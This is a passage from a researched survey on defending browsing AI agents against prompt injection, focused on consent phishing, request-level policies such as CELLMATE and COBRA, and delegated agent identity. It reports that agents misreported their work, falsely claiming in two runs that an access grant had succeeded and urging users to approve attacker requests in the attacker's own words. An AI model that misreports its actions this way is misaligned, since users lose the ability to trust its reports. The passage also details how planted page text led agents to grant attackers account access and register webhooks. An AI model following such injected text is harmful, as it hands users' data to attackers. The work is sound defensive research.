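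In June 2026 Hossen tested how easily text on a web page could lead an agent to approve such a request.

### Consent phishing

Attackers already use this trick on people, and security staff call it consent phishing. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* describes the usual steps. The attacker registers an application with Microsoft's cloud platform, has it request access to contacts, email or documents, and tricks someone into approving the request, often through a link in an email. The attacker never needs the person's password. The link leads to the genuine consent screen of a legitimate service, which makes the request easier to trust. Microsoft has tracked a continued increase in these emails.

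Neither resetting the password nor requiring a second login check removes the application's access. An administrator has to find the grant and revoke it. The approval may take up to 24 hours to appear in Microsoft's audit log, and Microsoft advises organizations with many applications and users to review their grants weekly. An attacker could therefore have several days to copy mail before anyone looks.

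An attacker may only need to write something on a page that the browsing agent will read, and doesn't have to persuade a person to click.

Defences against clickjacking, like those against cross-site request forgery, don't help much here. In clickjacking, an attacker's page loads the genuine consent screen in a disguised frame so that the user clicks the approval button without knowing it. Services prevent this by refusing to let the screen load inside another site's frame, but an agent opens the screen directly.

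### The two test settings

Hossen built a small test website with the attacker's text and the service on separate origins. The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. They received the pages as text, without screenshots, and could take at most 12 steps.

In the first setting, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page. It reads like routine workflow text and describes the work as waiting for an approval, but it does not tell the agent to ignore the user's task. A link in the note leads to a consent screen, where an application called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. The only button on the screen is "Approve access".

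The second setting involves a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends notices of events in an account. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note in that guide supplies an address to register. If the agent registers it, whoever controls the address receives the account's later billing events.

Hossen counts both actions as unauthorized because the user named neither the application nor the address. The consent case is the clearer failure, since the user asked only for a summary. In the webhook case, the user asked for setup work, and a human assistant with the same instruction might also have trusted the guide.

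The experiment had three kinds of control run. In the first, the task was the same but a harmless note replaced the attacker's. In the second, the user's task asked for the approval or registration and gave the details, so an agent that completed it behaved correctly. The third, a near miss, used only the consent screen. The task authorized the right application for one account, but the page asked for access to a different one.

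### Results without a defence

The agents completed the attacker's action in all 73 runs that had an attack and no defence (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When the page had a harmless note instead, the agents sent no request in any of 92 runs. In 72 of those, however, the page had no link to the consent screen, so the agent had no obvious way to get there. The other 20 are a better comparison because the webhook guide still linked to the settings page.

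The consent screen gave the agents some reason to hesitate. In all 53 approvals, it showed a permission with "privileged" in its name. In 10 of them, it also included a request to review the details before approving.

The rate of 73 out of 73 comes from tests of two models with a direct note in plain view. On another version of the pages, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the request in 4 of 10 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all 10. When Hossen worded the note less directly and put it in small print, Haiku approved the request in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. But an attacker can presumably try several wordings, so these lower rates are only slightly reassuring.

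### Telling the model the rule

Hossen then added a written policy to Haiku's prompt. Under the policy, only the user's task, not text on web pages, could authorize a grant, and the agent was to refuse unrelated approvals and finish the rest of its work. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. The policy also slightly reduced the approvals that the user had asked for, with the agent completing only nine of ten.

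On a different version of the pages, only one attack in ten succeeded under the same policy. This version used the familiar term "OAuth consent", put both parties on one site under addresses that named their roles, and marked the attacker's note as untrusted in the page's code. The model may well have responded to these cues, which a real attacker would not provide. The two versions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which cue mattered.

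With ten runs each, the drop from ten successful attacks to seven could easily be chance. The gap between seven and one is harder to attribute to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02). A developer who tried the policy only on the labelled pages would have thought it worked quite well.

### The authority envelope gate

As with Hardy's compiler, the permission comes from one party and the choice of target from another. Both are present when the request reaches the service, so Hossen put a check there, called the authority envelope gate. The envelope is the set of grants named in the user's task. Software fixes it before the agent opens any page, so nothing the agent reads can change it.

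Let E(t) be the pairs of application and account that task t names. The service keeps its own record of the pending request, with an application c, an account a and a scope s₀. If the agent submits an approval with scope s, the gate accepts it only if

(c, a) ∈ E(t) and s = s₀

A webhook's address must match the one in the task character for character. If the task is only to write a summary, it includes nothing to approve, so its envelope is empty and the gate blocks every grant.

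Hossen tried two ways of producing the envelope. In one, a simple program extracted the names from the user's task. In the other, the test's configuration listed them, much as an application might pass them to the service. In PAuth, the service also compares requests with the user's task, but a language model interprets the task.

| Runs | Number of runs | Agent sent the request | Service carried it out |
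|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Attack, with the gate | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Harmless note | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Task names the action, with the gate | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Near miss, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the gate | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Near miss, GPT-5.5, with the gate | 8 | 0 | 0 |

As in Hagverdiyev's experiment, the zero follows from the design, because both attack tasks have an empty envelope. The agents were just as misled as before and kept trying, which is more informative. They sent 103 requests in those 70 runs, so the check would have been of little use if it had failed on a second attempt.

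The near-miss control is a better test of the comparison. The task authorized access to the account Billing Workspace Archive, but the request on the page was for Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate blocked it each time. An envelope that specified only the application would have allowed these approvals.

GPT-5.5 never submitted the wrong account in its eight runs, and it noted in its final answers that the two names did not match. But when the user had asked only for a summary, it approved the attacker's request every time and did not treat the lack of any authorization as a reason to stop.

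If a user asks an agent to complete the setup tasks in a guide without specifying an address, the gate will not register any address from that guide, even a legitimate one. The user has to repeat the request and include the address. Every address in the test guides belonged to the attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how often this rule would block legitimate work.

### When the agent recommends the approval

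In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent used its final report to tell the user to approve the access request as a next step, usually in the attacker's own words. In two others, it falsely reported that the access had been approved. The agent did not point out in any of the reports that the request fell outside the task.

The agent's report takes the place of the phishing email, and it comes from an assistant the user chose. If the user follows the advice in their own browser, the service receives a real approval from the account holder. A gate that applies only to agent-driven sessions would not stop that approval.

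Hossen recommends that the service tell the user directly what it refused, and that developers assume the agent's summary may contain text from web pages. The wording of the refusal may also matter. In the webhook runs, the error page said that the service could not add the address, and the agent correctly reported the failed registration every time. The consent error page said only that the review could not be completed.

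### What a real service would need

Hossen's service was synthetic. It had no login, recorded approvals without issuing tokens, and did not require a password before an approval. Some real services require users to re-enter their password before sensitive changes, and others require an administrator's consent for the riskiest permissions. Either step might have stopped some of the 53 approvals.

The program that extracted names from the task recognized only two sentence forms, one for each kind of authorized action, and treated any other task as containing no names. The 73 correct approvals therefore show that the gate works when it has the right envelope, but real users phrase requests in many other ways. Software that interpreted free-form requests would make mistakes, and each one would either block something the user wanted or allow something the user didn't want.

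The gate also checks the scope only against the service's own record of the request. The application chooses which scope to ask for, so even one the user named could ask for more than the user had in mind. Hossen acknowledges that a deployed envelope would have to specify the scope too.

The service also needs a way to detect that an agent is controlling the session, and it must receive the envelope through a channel that web pages cannot write to. A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could arrange this fairly easily, because it controls both the agents and the applications. If an agent visits hundreds of unrelated websites, each site would have to cooperate. The webhook check could instead run in the agent's browser as a limit on outgoing requests, because the request contains the full address. The check for a consent screen, however, needs the service's record of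 who is requesting what access.

An attacker who knows about the gate could also look for an ungated page with the same effect. A service would have to protect every route to lasting access, such as adding a collaborator or creating an access key.

### Asking for approval on another device

A service could also ask for approval somewhere the agent cannot click. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for getting approval on a separate device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a bank teller who needs to identify a customer, or a shopper who wants to approve a payment at a till. The exchange goes roughly like this:

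1. The application sends its request straight to the authorization server, without going through the user's browser. The request includes the scopes it wants and something that identifies the user, such as an email address or a phone number.
2. The server replies with an identifier for the request and contacts the user on a device they have registered, often a smartphone.
3. The user signs in on that device and approves or refuses.
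4. If the user approves, the application receives its access token.

The application can also supply a binding message, a short text shown on both devices so the user can check that both devices belong to the same transaction. The example in the standard is the code W4SCT.

South (2025) recommends CIBA for agents in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body that publishes CIBA. An agent may need permission hours after the user gave it a task, and CIBA lets it continue with other work until the user replies. South also expects binding messages to give users rich context about the request. That seems optimistic, because Fernandez and colleagues recommend a relatively short message in plain characters. Details such as a payment amount have to go elsewhere in the request. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, a draft of stricter rules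 for financial services, allows developers to put them in the scope or in an additional field.

### Whether a phone prompt would stop the attack

If Hossen's service had accepted approvals only on the user's phone, the agent could not have completed any of the 53 grants by itself. The service would have to disable its ordinary consent screen, because the attacker's application chooses how to ask for access and could otherwise use that screen. The agent's developer therefore cannot solve the problem by adopting CIBA for the agent's own requests. South makes the related point that browsing agents in general bypass controls on APIs because they work through the pages meant for people.

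The phone must also be out of the agent's reach. The server can contact the user by push notification, text message or email. Email would be a poor choice if the agent can open the user's mailbox, as the agent in the Comet attack did to read a login code. The protection would also be lost if the agent ran on the phone. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, advise against using CIBA when the request and the approval happen on the same device.

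Even when requests go to a separate phone, the user still has to refuse the bad ones. Kasselman and colleagues describe how attackers get people to approve requests that arrive without context. Some send a message beforehand that makes the request seem expected, and others send so many requests that the person approves one to make them stop. In one of their examples, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and triggers several suspicious transactions for the victim to decline. The victim, who now trusts the caller, then approves a final request to move the money to a "new account".

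A misled agent could prepare its user in much the same way. The user would read in the agent's report that the billing export is waiting for approval, then get the approval request on their phone. Hossen did not test this, but 49 of the 53 reports already contained the necessary advice.

A binding message would probably not expose the trick, because the attacker's application supplies the message and the attacker could make the same code appear on the page and on the phone. A user who has left an agent to work alone may not see the page at all. The OpenID Foundation warns of a similar weakness when a fraudster starts a request at the same time as a genuine one for similar access. Comparing the codes may then be the user's only way to tell the two requests apart.

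Several of the defences that Kasselman and colleagues recommend are aimed at remote attackers. One is to make the user sign in before anyone can start a request, but an agent in the user's session is already signed in. Another is to check that the two devices are close together. They prefer FIDO2/WebAuthn, a set of login standards that can confirm this over Bluetooth. If the agent works on the user's laptop, the phone is probably close enough to pass the check.

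Their more useful advice here is that the prompt should show who started the request, why, and what approval would do, and that the button for refusing should be at least as prominent as the one for approving. CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the user must give the application before it can send a prompt. The code should block prompts from an unknown application, as long as the user has not told it to the agent and does not enter it on the attacker's page.

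Frequent prompts are a problem on a phone too. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung conclude in *AI Identity* (2026) that approval through CIBA "cannot scale" to the speed of autonomous agents. That objection matters much less for new grants of access, because most people seldom connect a new application to their account. South suggests allowing routine actions automatically and sending only unusual ones to the user's device for approval.

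The gate could help decide which requests are unusual. A service that knew the user's task could approve the grants named in it and send the rest to the user's phone, showing the task beside each request. The user in Hossen's first setting would then see that they had asked for a summary and that Billing Export Helper was requesting access to Billing Workspace. This should be much easier to judge than the request alone, even for someone who has just read the agent's advice to approve it.

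## Limiting a logged-in session at the level of HTTP requests

The authority envelope gate and the phone prompt can stop an agent from granting access to a stranger's application, but they don't stop a misled agent from using the user's session for other actions, such as deleting a project or ordering from a shop. A narrow token would limit those actions, but most websites don't issue one. Meng and colleagues propose CELLMATE, which leaves the user's cookies in the browser and limits the requests an agent can send with them.

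### Why rules about clicks fail

A browsing agent acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, but it is hard to limit through rules on those actions because a click has no fixed meaning. A click can open an email or delete it, and the same point on the screen can hold different buttons depending on the site, the state of the page and the screen's resolution. A rule that allowed clicks only at the coordinates (246, 1023), for example, would make no sense.

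Blocking one kind of action doesn't work well either, because an agent can usually reach the same page another way. In the Hacker News example, an agent that could not go to the site directly got there through a search engine.

Security researchers call this problem a semantic gap. People state a rule by its meaning ("don't delete my emails"), but the software can only check actions that have no such meaning. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), traditional computer systems avoid much of this problem with several layers, each suited to certain rules. The operating system can restrict which files a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a high-level instruction into low-level actions with no such layers in between.

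### Checking requests instead of clicks

A browser has to send a site an HTTP request to load a page or save a change. Each request has an address and a method. GET normally fetches something, and POST normally submits data. On GitLab, a site for managing code, a POST request to the path "/-/user_settings/ssh_keys" adds an SSH key to the user's account. Whoever holds that key can then access the user's code from another computer without a password. CELLMATE checks requests because an action such as saving the key produces the same request whether the agent finds the form through a menu, a link or a search.

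CELLMATE does not check messages sent over WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and that many sites use for live updates. These messages are often in a format specific to the site. Meng and colleagues also assume that the agent acts only on web pages and cannot change browser settings or open local files.

### From sitemap to policy

CELLMATE works in three phases:

1. **Registration.** The website's developers publish an agent sitemap. An ordinary sitemap lists a site's pages for search engines, while an agent sitemap lists the requests that matter for security and describes what each one does. The developers, a company's administrators or a trusted third party also write a set of policies that allow, deny or set conditions on these actions.
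2. **Choosing a policy.** When the user gives the agent a task, a language model predicts which sites it involves and picks the smallest sufficient set of policies for each. The model sees the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so text on a page cannot influence its choice. The user can review and change the result before confirming it.
3. **Enforcement.** A Chrome extension checks each request from the agent's browser session against the chosen policies. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them.

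The task has to name the site. For "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon", the model can select Amazon's policies, but for "purchase a coffee maker", CELLMATE grants nothing. This is safe, but inconvenient when the user wants the agent to find the best shop.

### Checking out on Amazon below $50

Suppose the user asks the agent to look at their Amazon cart and place the order if it comes to under $50. Meng and colleagues, who use this example, wrote a partial sitemap for Amazon to show how this would work:

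| Request | Meaning in the sitemap | Policy for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST to the cart | UpdateCart | Not selected |
| POST to the order address | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is no more than $50 |

The third policy has a blank for the maximum amount, which the language model fills in from the task. When the agent tries to place the order, the extension allows the request only if

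totalAmount ≤ maxAmount, where maxAmount = 50

(This would also allow a total of exactly $50, although the user said "under".)

The order request doesn't contain the total, which appears only on the checkout page, and that page is gone by the time the request leaves the browser. The sitemap therefore specifies where on the page to find the total, and the extension keeps a copy of the latest value. This copy can be out of date if the agent raises a quantity and places the order before the page updates. To reduce this risk, Meng and colleagues slow down rapid changes with a small program placed between the agent and the browser.

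The example sitemap finds the total by taking the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for gift wrapping, the fourth line might hold a different number. Meng and colleagues recommend that sites attach a permanent label to the total instead, but only Amazon could add one to its pages.

A limit on each order also doesn't limit the number of orders, so an agent could check out two carts at $49 each. CELLMATE can count matching requests and allow only one.

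With that count, the permissions fit this task almost exactly, because the agent cannot add anything to the cart. If the user instead asked it to find and buy a coffee maker for less than $50, it would need permission to update the cart. A misleading product review could then lead it to buy a different product for $49.

### How well models choose the policies

Meng and colleagues tested the choice of policies on 209 tasks at shops, travel sites and code-sharing sites, using Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Some policies also needed a value, such as a maximum price. The table gives the range across the three models:

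| Kind of site | Tasks | Right policies | Right policies and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 96.6% to 99.3% | 81.3% to 96.9% (of 32 tasks) |
| Travel | 36 | 94.4% to 100% | 100% (of 5 tasks) |
| Code sharing | 24 | 95.8% to 100% | No values needed |

This is much better than Noyan's classifier, which withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but choosing from a short list written for one site is probably easier than predicting permissions for office work in general.

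The models sometimes granted permissions a task didn't need and sometimes left out ones it did. Asked to create a wishlist and add a sofa costing less than $300, one model chose a policy for the shopping cart because that policy mentioned a price limit. Another task was to create a list and then rename it, and the model left out permission to rename.

Meng and colleagues had rewritten the tasks to name the site naturally and include realistic limits. People's own requests are often vaguer, so accuracy in everyday use could well be lower. In a separate test, models identified the sites in a task with 93.1% to 100% accuracy when the task named at least one.

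### Blocking the WASP attacks

Meng and colleagues tested security with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browsing agents. Its attacks are fairly weak. When the team reran it, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models they tried, so a defence could look good on WASP just because the model ignored the injected text.

The CELLMATE evaluation assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. The user's task was to comment on a GitLab issue or upvote it. Twelve scripts directly attempted a benchmark's GitLab attacks, including deleting a project, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key, and CELLMATE blocked all of them.

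The chosen policies permitted none of these actions, so the result mainly shows that the enforcement software works, much like the zeros in Hagverdiyev's experiment. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's attacks on a copy of Reddit. Most of those are meant to make the agent post phishing or abusive comments, and a policy that permits comments does not restrict their wording.

In a later test, most of the protection depended on the sitemaps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that reuses CELLMATE's software and its sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit. Without sitemaps, COBRA could only limit which sites the agent contacted. It stopped the 5 attacks that involved another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps, it stopped all 19. WASP's two remaining attacks depended on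 the wording of a permitted comment, which neither version could check.

Checking requests takes little time. Eleven page loads on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% more), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% more). A user would hardly notice the delay, because the agent usually spends much longer waiting for its language model.

### When hostile text causes a permitted request

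CELLMATE doesn't track why the agent made a request. If the policies let an agent read and comment on GitLab issues, an injected instruction might make the agent copy a private issue into a public comment. The policies would permit each request, and the leaked data would stay on GitLab.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by tracking where information comes from, as Rajani and colleagues did in their small programming language. Website operators label parts of each page to show whether the text is trustworthy and who may see it. On a shop's product page, for example, the agent would see the price but only a placeholder for a customer's review. The agent can pass the review to a separate model that has no tools, or it can read the review itself and lose some freedom to act. SPIDES asks the user before the agent takes an action on a trusted site if untrusted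 text may have influenced that action, and before the agent sends data to a site that isn't permitted to see it.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they had built. They assumed that the attacker could dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, and SPIDES still blocked every attack. The agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But the test sites had perfect labels from the start, and labelling every review, message and account detail would be a lot of work for a real website.

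COBRA instead fixes the agent's plan in advance. Before any page loads, one model turns the user's request into a program with branches for what the agent might find. For example, the program might buy an item if its price is at most $50 and otherwise stop. A second model reads the pages and reports their contents but cannot change the program. COBRA sets separate limits for each branch and checks every request against the limits for the current step. Zingrillo and colleagues argue that CELLMATE's single set of permissions is too loose for such tasks, because a misled agent can change course and still use permissions meant for another part of the task.

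The agent is less capable because its plan has to account in advance for what it will find. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for the same model working without a fixed plan.

COBRA also has trouble with the Amazon order if the request doesn't include the total. Its second model then has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement might display a convincing false price. CELLMATE handles this better because it reads the total from the place the sitemap specifies.

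CELLMATE is also limited to single tasks. If the user follows up with "now message the seller", the permissions for the first task won't cover it. Meng and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work, but a personal assistant would need to handle many follow-ups like this in a day.

### Who writes the sitemaps

Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 of GitLab's project functions. The work was fairly systematic because GitLab's source code is public and already links each address to the code that handles it. Someone would have to update the sitemap whenever GitLab added or changed a relevant function. A misled agent may be able to use an omitted function to do damage that is blocked elsewhere, just as it might use a page that Hossen's gate doesn't cover. According to Meng and colleagues, an incomplete sitemap leaves users no worse off than they are today.

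They expect websites to do this work because it protects users and because developers already maintain similar files, such as API documentation and browser security rules. They also doubt that most sites will soon offer MCP tools, noting that the move to encrypted web connections took about two decades. A sitemap is less work than a new interface, but the same doubt applies to it. The owner of a site that earns money from advertisements may not want to help agents.

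Meng and colleagues suggest that vetted third-party groups could maintain policies, much as volunteers maintain EasyList, a filter list that many ad blockers use. Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that explores a website and drafts its sitemap. Without human corrections, the drafts covered everything needed for 18 of 26 tasks on a copy of Reddit and 18 of 25 tasks on other sites. Somebody still has to check the drafts, because COBRA cannot limit a field, such as a price, that the draft leaves out.

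### Permission manifests

A permission manifest requires less of a website. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agent-permissions.json, modelled on robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

The file can set rules for parts of a page, such as allowing agents to click "Post" at most ten times an hour or requiring a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link. It can also include guidelines in ordinary language, such as that agents must add "_bot" to the username when they create an account, and it can direct agents to the site's API if there is one.

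These are rules about clicks, but they avoid part of the problem with coordinates because the site's developers know what each button does and can identify it by its name in the page's code instead of its position. The developers still have to cover every way of doing the same thing. For example, a site that forbids clicking "Post" may also need to forbid submitting the form, in case the agent can do that by pressing Enter.

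Marro and colleagues leave enforcement out of the standard so that small sites can use it without extra infrastructure. An agent's developer decides whether to follow the file. Developers who do can build the page rules into the software that controls the browser, which then blocks a forbidden click even if the model attempts it. The ordinary-language guidelines go to the model, which may not follow them. A hostile site could use these guidelines for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

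Manifests are meant mainly to help websites that now block all agents because they can't tell which ones will behave. They offer the user less protection because the site writes the same rules for every task. A calendar site could forbid agents from deleting events, but it could not forbid deletions only when the user has asked the agent to move an appointment.

### Prismata

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between the agent and the browser that requires nothing from websites. The layer works out who wrote each part of a page: the site's developers, its users, a seller on a marketplace or an outside party such as an advertiser. It hides the parts the task doesn't need and prevents the agent from using buttons outside the task.

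A language model has to do this sorting, and an attacker's text may mislead that model too. Prismata therefore gives it very little at a time. The elements of a web page are nested, so a "Reply" button might be inside a review, which is inside a section headed "Reviews". To judge a button, the model gets only the user's task, the button and the elements that enclose it.

In an example from Villa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a product review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The model, which isn't shown the review, classifies the account settings button as unnecessary for the task, so Prismata disables the button.

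This would fail if the attacker's text enclosed the button, so a second check reads the page from the outside in. When it reaches the heading "Reviews", it labels everything in that section as users' content before reading any of it. Nested content can never receive a more trusted label than the content around it.

Villa and colleagues looked for exceptions in 5,664 web pages. Of 90,408 passages from users or outside parties, only 94 contained something the agent could click or fill in and had no earlier sign of who wrote them. Language models did the labelling, so the exact number is uncertain, but such cases seem rare.

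On copies of real websites, three kinds of pop-up attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without Prismata and 0.7% with it. With no attack, the agent's task success rate fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The extra model calls raised the cost of a 20-task run from $1.11 to $1.62, even when Prismata reused saved results from earlier pages. Prismata handles only text, so it would not protect an agent that works from screenshots against instructions hidden in an image. It also cannot help when the task requires the agent to read reviews and a reviewer has lied.

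The proposals ask different people to do the work:

| Proposal | Who has to act | What stops a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The site or a trusted third party writes the sitemap and policies, and the user confirms the choice | A browser extension that checks requests |
| SPIDES | The site labels its pages, and the user lists trusted sites | Software around the agent that tracks information |
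| Permission manifest | The site publishes rules, and the agent's developer chooses to follow them | The agent's own software, for rules about page elements |
| Prismata | The agent's developer | Software that applies labels from language models |

Prismata is the easiest to introduce because one developer could add it for every site at once. Its weakness is that it has to infer what a button does, whereas a good sitemap specifies what the request does.

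### Adoption so far

Websites have barely begun to cooperate. Zingrillo and colleagues reported in October 2026 that sites rarely publish agent sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote in an early 2026 version of their paper that they had not yet taken the idea to a standards body. Marro and colleagues have released a Python library for agents and a tool that generates manifests, but acknowledge that the effect will depend on adoption.

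Chrome's Agent Origin Sets, described earlier, are a coarser control. For each task, Google divides the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act. The agent cannot see embedded frames from sites outside these sets. According to Google Cloud, a separate model also checks a description of each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. Neither control needs a sitemap. But once Chrome lets the agent act on GitLab, the site limits allow it both to post a comment and to add an SSH key, so blocking only the second action depends on the separate model.

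Imbue's *fine grained http permissions for ai agents* describes Latchkey, a tool that people can already use to limit an agent's requests. Users write their own rules for what an agent may send to a service, which is useful when the service's tokens have no scopes or only broad ones. In Imbue's example, an agent saves research notes in a note-taking program called Memos. Latchkey suits programmers who know the service's API, but few other people could write such rules.

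### How close this comes to a scoped token

For the Amazon order, CELLMATE can set narrower limits than most OAuth scopes, since it restricts the amount and the number of purchases. A bank's sitemap could similarly limit a transfer to $100 for Bob, as long as the amount and recipient appeared in the request or somewhere reliable on the page. The user would not have to wait for the bank to offer a new kind of token.

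CELLMATE enforces its limits only in the agent's browser. A service would refuse a forbidden request made with a scoped token, but it would accept one that got past CELLMATE, because the cookie still carries all of the user's permissions. Another browser extension that interfered with the checks could let such a request through, and a thief who copied the cookie could use it elsewhere without any limits. The service also can't tell the agent from the user, so it can't cut off the agent alone.

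Tokens can also set finer limits on what an agent can read, as Google's free-or-busy calendar scope does. CELLMATE can block a page or let it load, but it does not remove private details from a page the task needs.

On the dental practice's website, which has neither tokens nor a sitemap, CELLMATE could keep a misled agent away from the patient's mail and bank but could not stop it from cancelling the appointment.

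## Agents with identities and accounts of their own

A service that could tell an agent from its user could give the agent fewer rights, log its actions separately and block it without logging the user out. The agent can make this possible by carrying a token that identifies both it and its user, or by having an account of its own.

### Impersonation and delegation

South calls it impersonation when an agent acts in a way the service cannot distinguish from the user's own actions. An agent in the user's signed-in browser always impersonates the user, even with the user's full agreement. Under delegation, the user grants the agent limited authority, and the service can see both the user and the agent.

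The difference matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose an appointment disappears from a calendar. If the agent was impersonating the user, the log shows that the user deleted it, and nobody can tell from the log whether the user, the agent or a thief with a stolen cookie did it. *Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem when people give agents their passwords. It describes the practice as especially harmful in finance and health care, where organizations need to be able to prove who did what.

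An ordinary OAuth token is partly delegated, since the service knows which application holds it. South considers this too little information, because the application's identifier may not distinguish one agent from another or identify anyone responsible. Through dynamic client registration, a program can register itself with a server and receive an identifier without any link to a real developer or company.

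### A token for two parties

South recommends a token that identifies the user and the agent separately. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of values called claims. The "sub" claim (for subject) identifies the user, and the "act" claim (for actor) identifies the agent. For the dentist errand, the contents might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
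  "aud": "https://api.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-730" },
  "scope": "events.edit",
  "exp": 1796396400
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" (for audience) identifies the service that should accept it. The expiry time counts seconds from the start of 1970, and here it means 15:00 UTC on December 4, 2026. When the agent asks to move the appointment, the calendar service would do roughly the following:

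1. Check the issuer's signature, which would no longer match if someone had changed a claim.
2. Check that it trusts this issuer, that the token is meant for this service, and that it has not expired.
3. Check that the scope covers editing events and that user-4821 may edit this one.
4. Apply any rules for agents, such as a ban on deleting calendars or a block on agent-730.
5. Move the appointment and log both identifiers.

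| What the agent used | Log entry |
|---|---|
| The user's session | user-4821 moved event 93 |
| The delegated token | agent-730 moved event 93 for user-4821 |

If the dental practice's website had misled the agent into choosing the wrong day, the token would still have passed every check. But the user could see in the log that the agent made the change. The service could look up what else agent-730 had done and revoke its token without signing the user out.

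Revoking a credential is harder when one agent passes work to another. Some tokens let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know which copies exist. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations a credential permits. If a token allows only one edit, an agent can make at most one harmful edit before the token is revoked.

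Identifying the agent also puts its user's privacy at risk. If an agent uses the same identifier at a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, those companies could combine their records of its user. South points to cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact, such as permission to read medical data, without revealing its identity. Fitting these methods into existing identity standards remains difficult.

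### Credentials that describe the agent

South and seven colleagues had proposed a fuller set of credentials in January 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It consists of three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** is the kind that people already use when they sign in to one site through another.
- The **agent's ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
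- The **delegation token** connects the other two. It contains a reference to each, along with the limits on the agent's authority and the conditions under which it expires. The user signs it.

A service can check that the three tokens belong together before it gives the agent access. The delegation token can also include an address where the service reports what the agent did.

One of the paper's examples describes a problem that arises without an attack or a disobedient agent. A physician uses an agent to suggest diagnoses, and it logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it the whole patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard warning that it did not use everything, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's credentials had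 shown that it could not process video, the portal could have asked for a person to review the recording.

This is a good argument for telling services more than the agent's name. But a valid signature shows only who made a statement about the agent, not whether the statement is true. If a developer overstated what its agent could do, the portal would have no warning.

The January proposal also requires more of users than South's later one. Users sign the delegation themselves, so somebody has to give ordinary people signing keys and a safe place to keep them. In the later proposal, which uses the "sub" and "act" claims, the authorization server signs the token and the user only has to approve it.

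### Where the standards stand

The "act" claim comes from OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, but services lack an agreed way to ask a user about one particular agent, issue the token and recognize that agent elsewhere. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no single standard covers an agent's identity from its creation to its removal.

Several people have sent proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes that an application specify the agent when it asks for the user's consent. The agent would then have to prove its own identity before the application received a token, and the token would record the whole chain from user to agent. South cites this draft as a way to achieve delegation, but the draft expired in February 2026.

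More recent drafts rely on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) describes how to combine OAuth with a system for identifying running software, and defines no new protocols. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta bring together several OAuth extensions, including ones for recording the user's consent and for chains of agents. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, adds no new claims to the token. Reusing existing parts should make adoption easier, but these drafts are individual submissions that the IETF has not endorsed.

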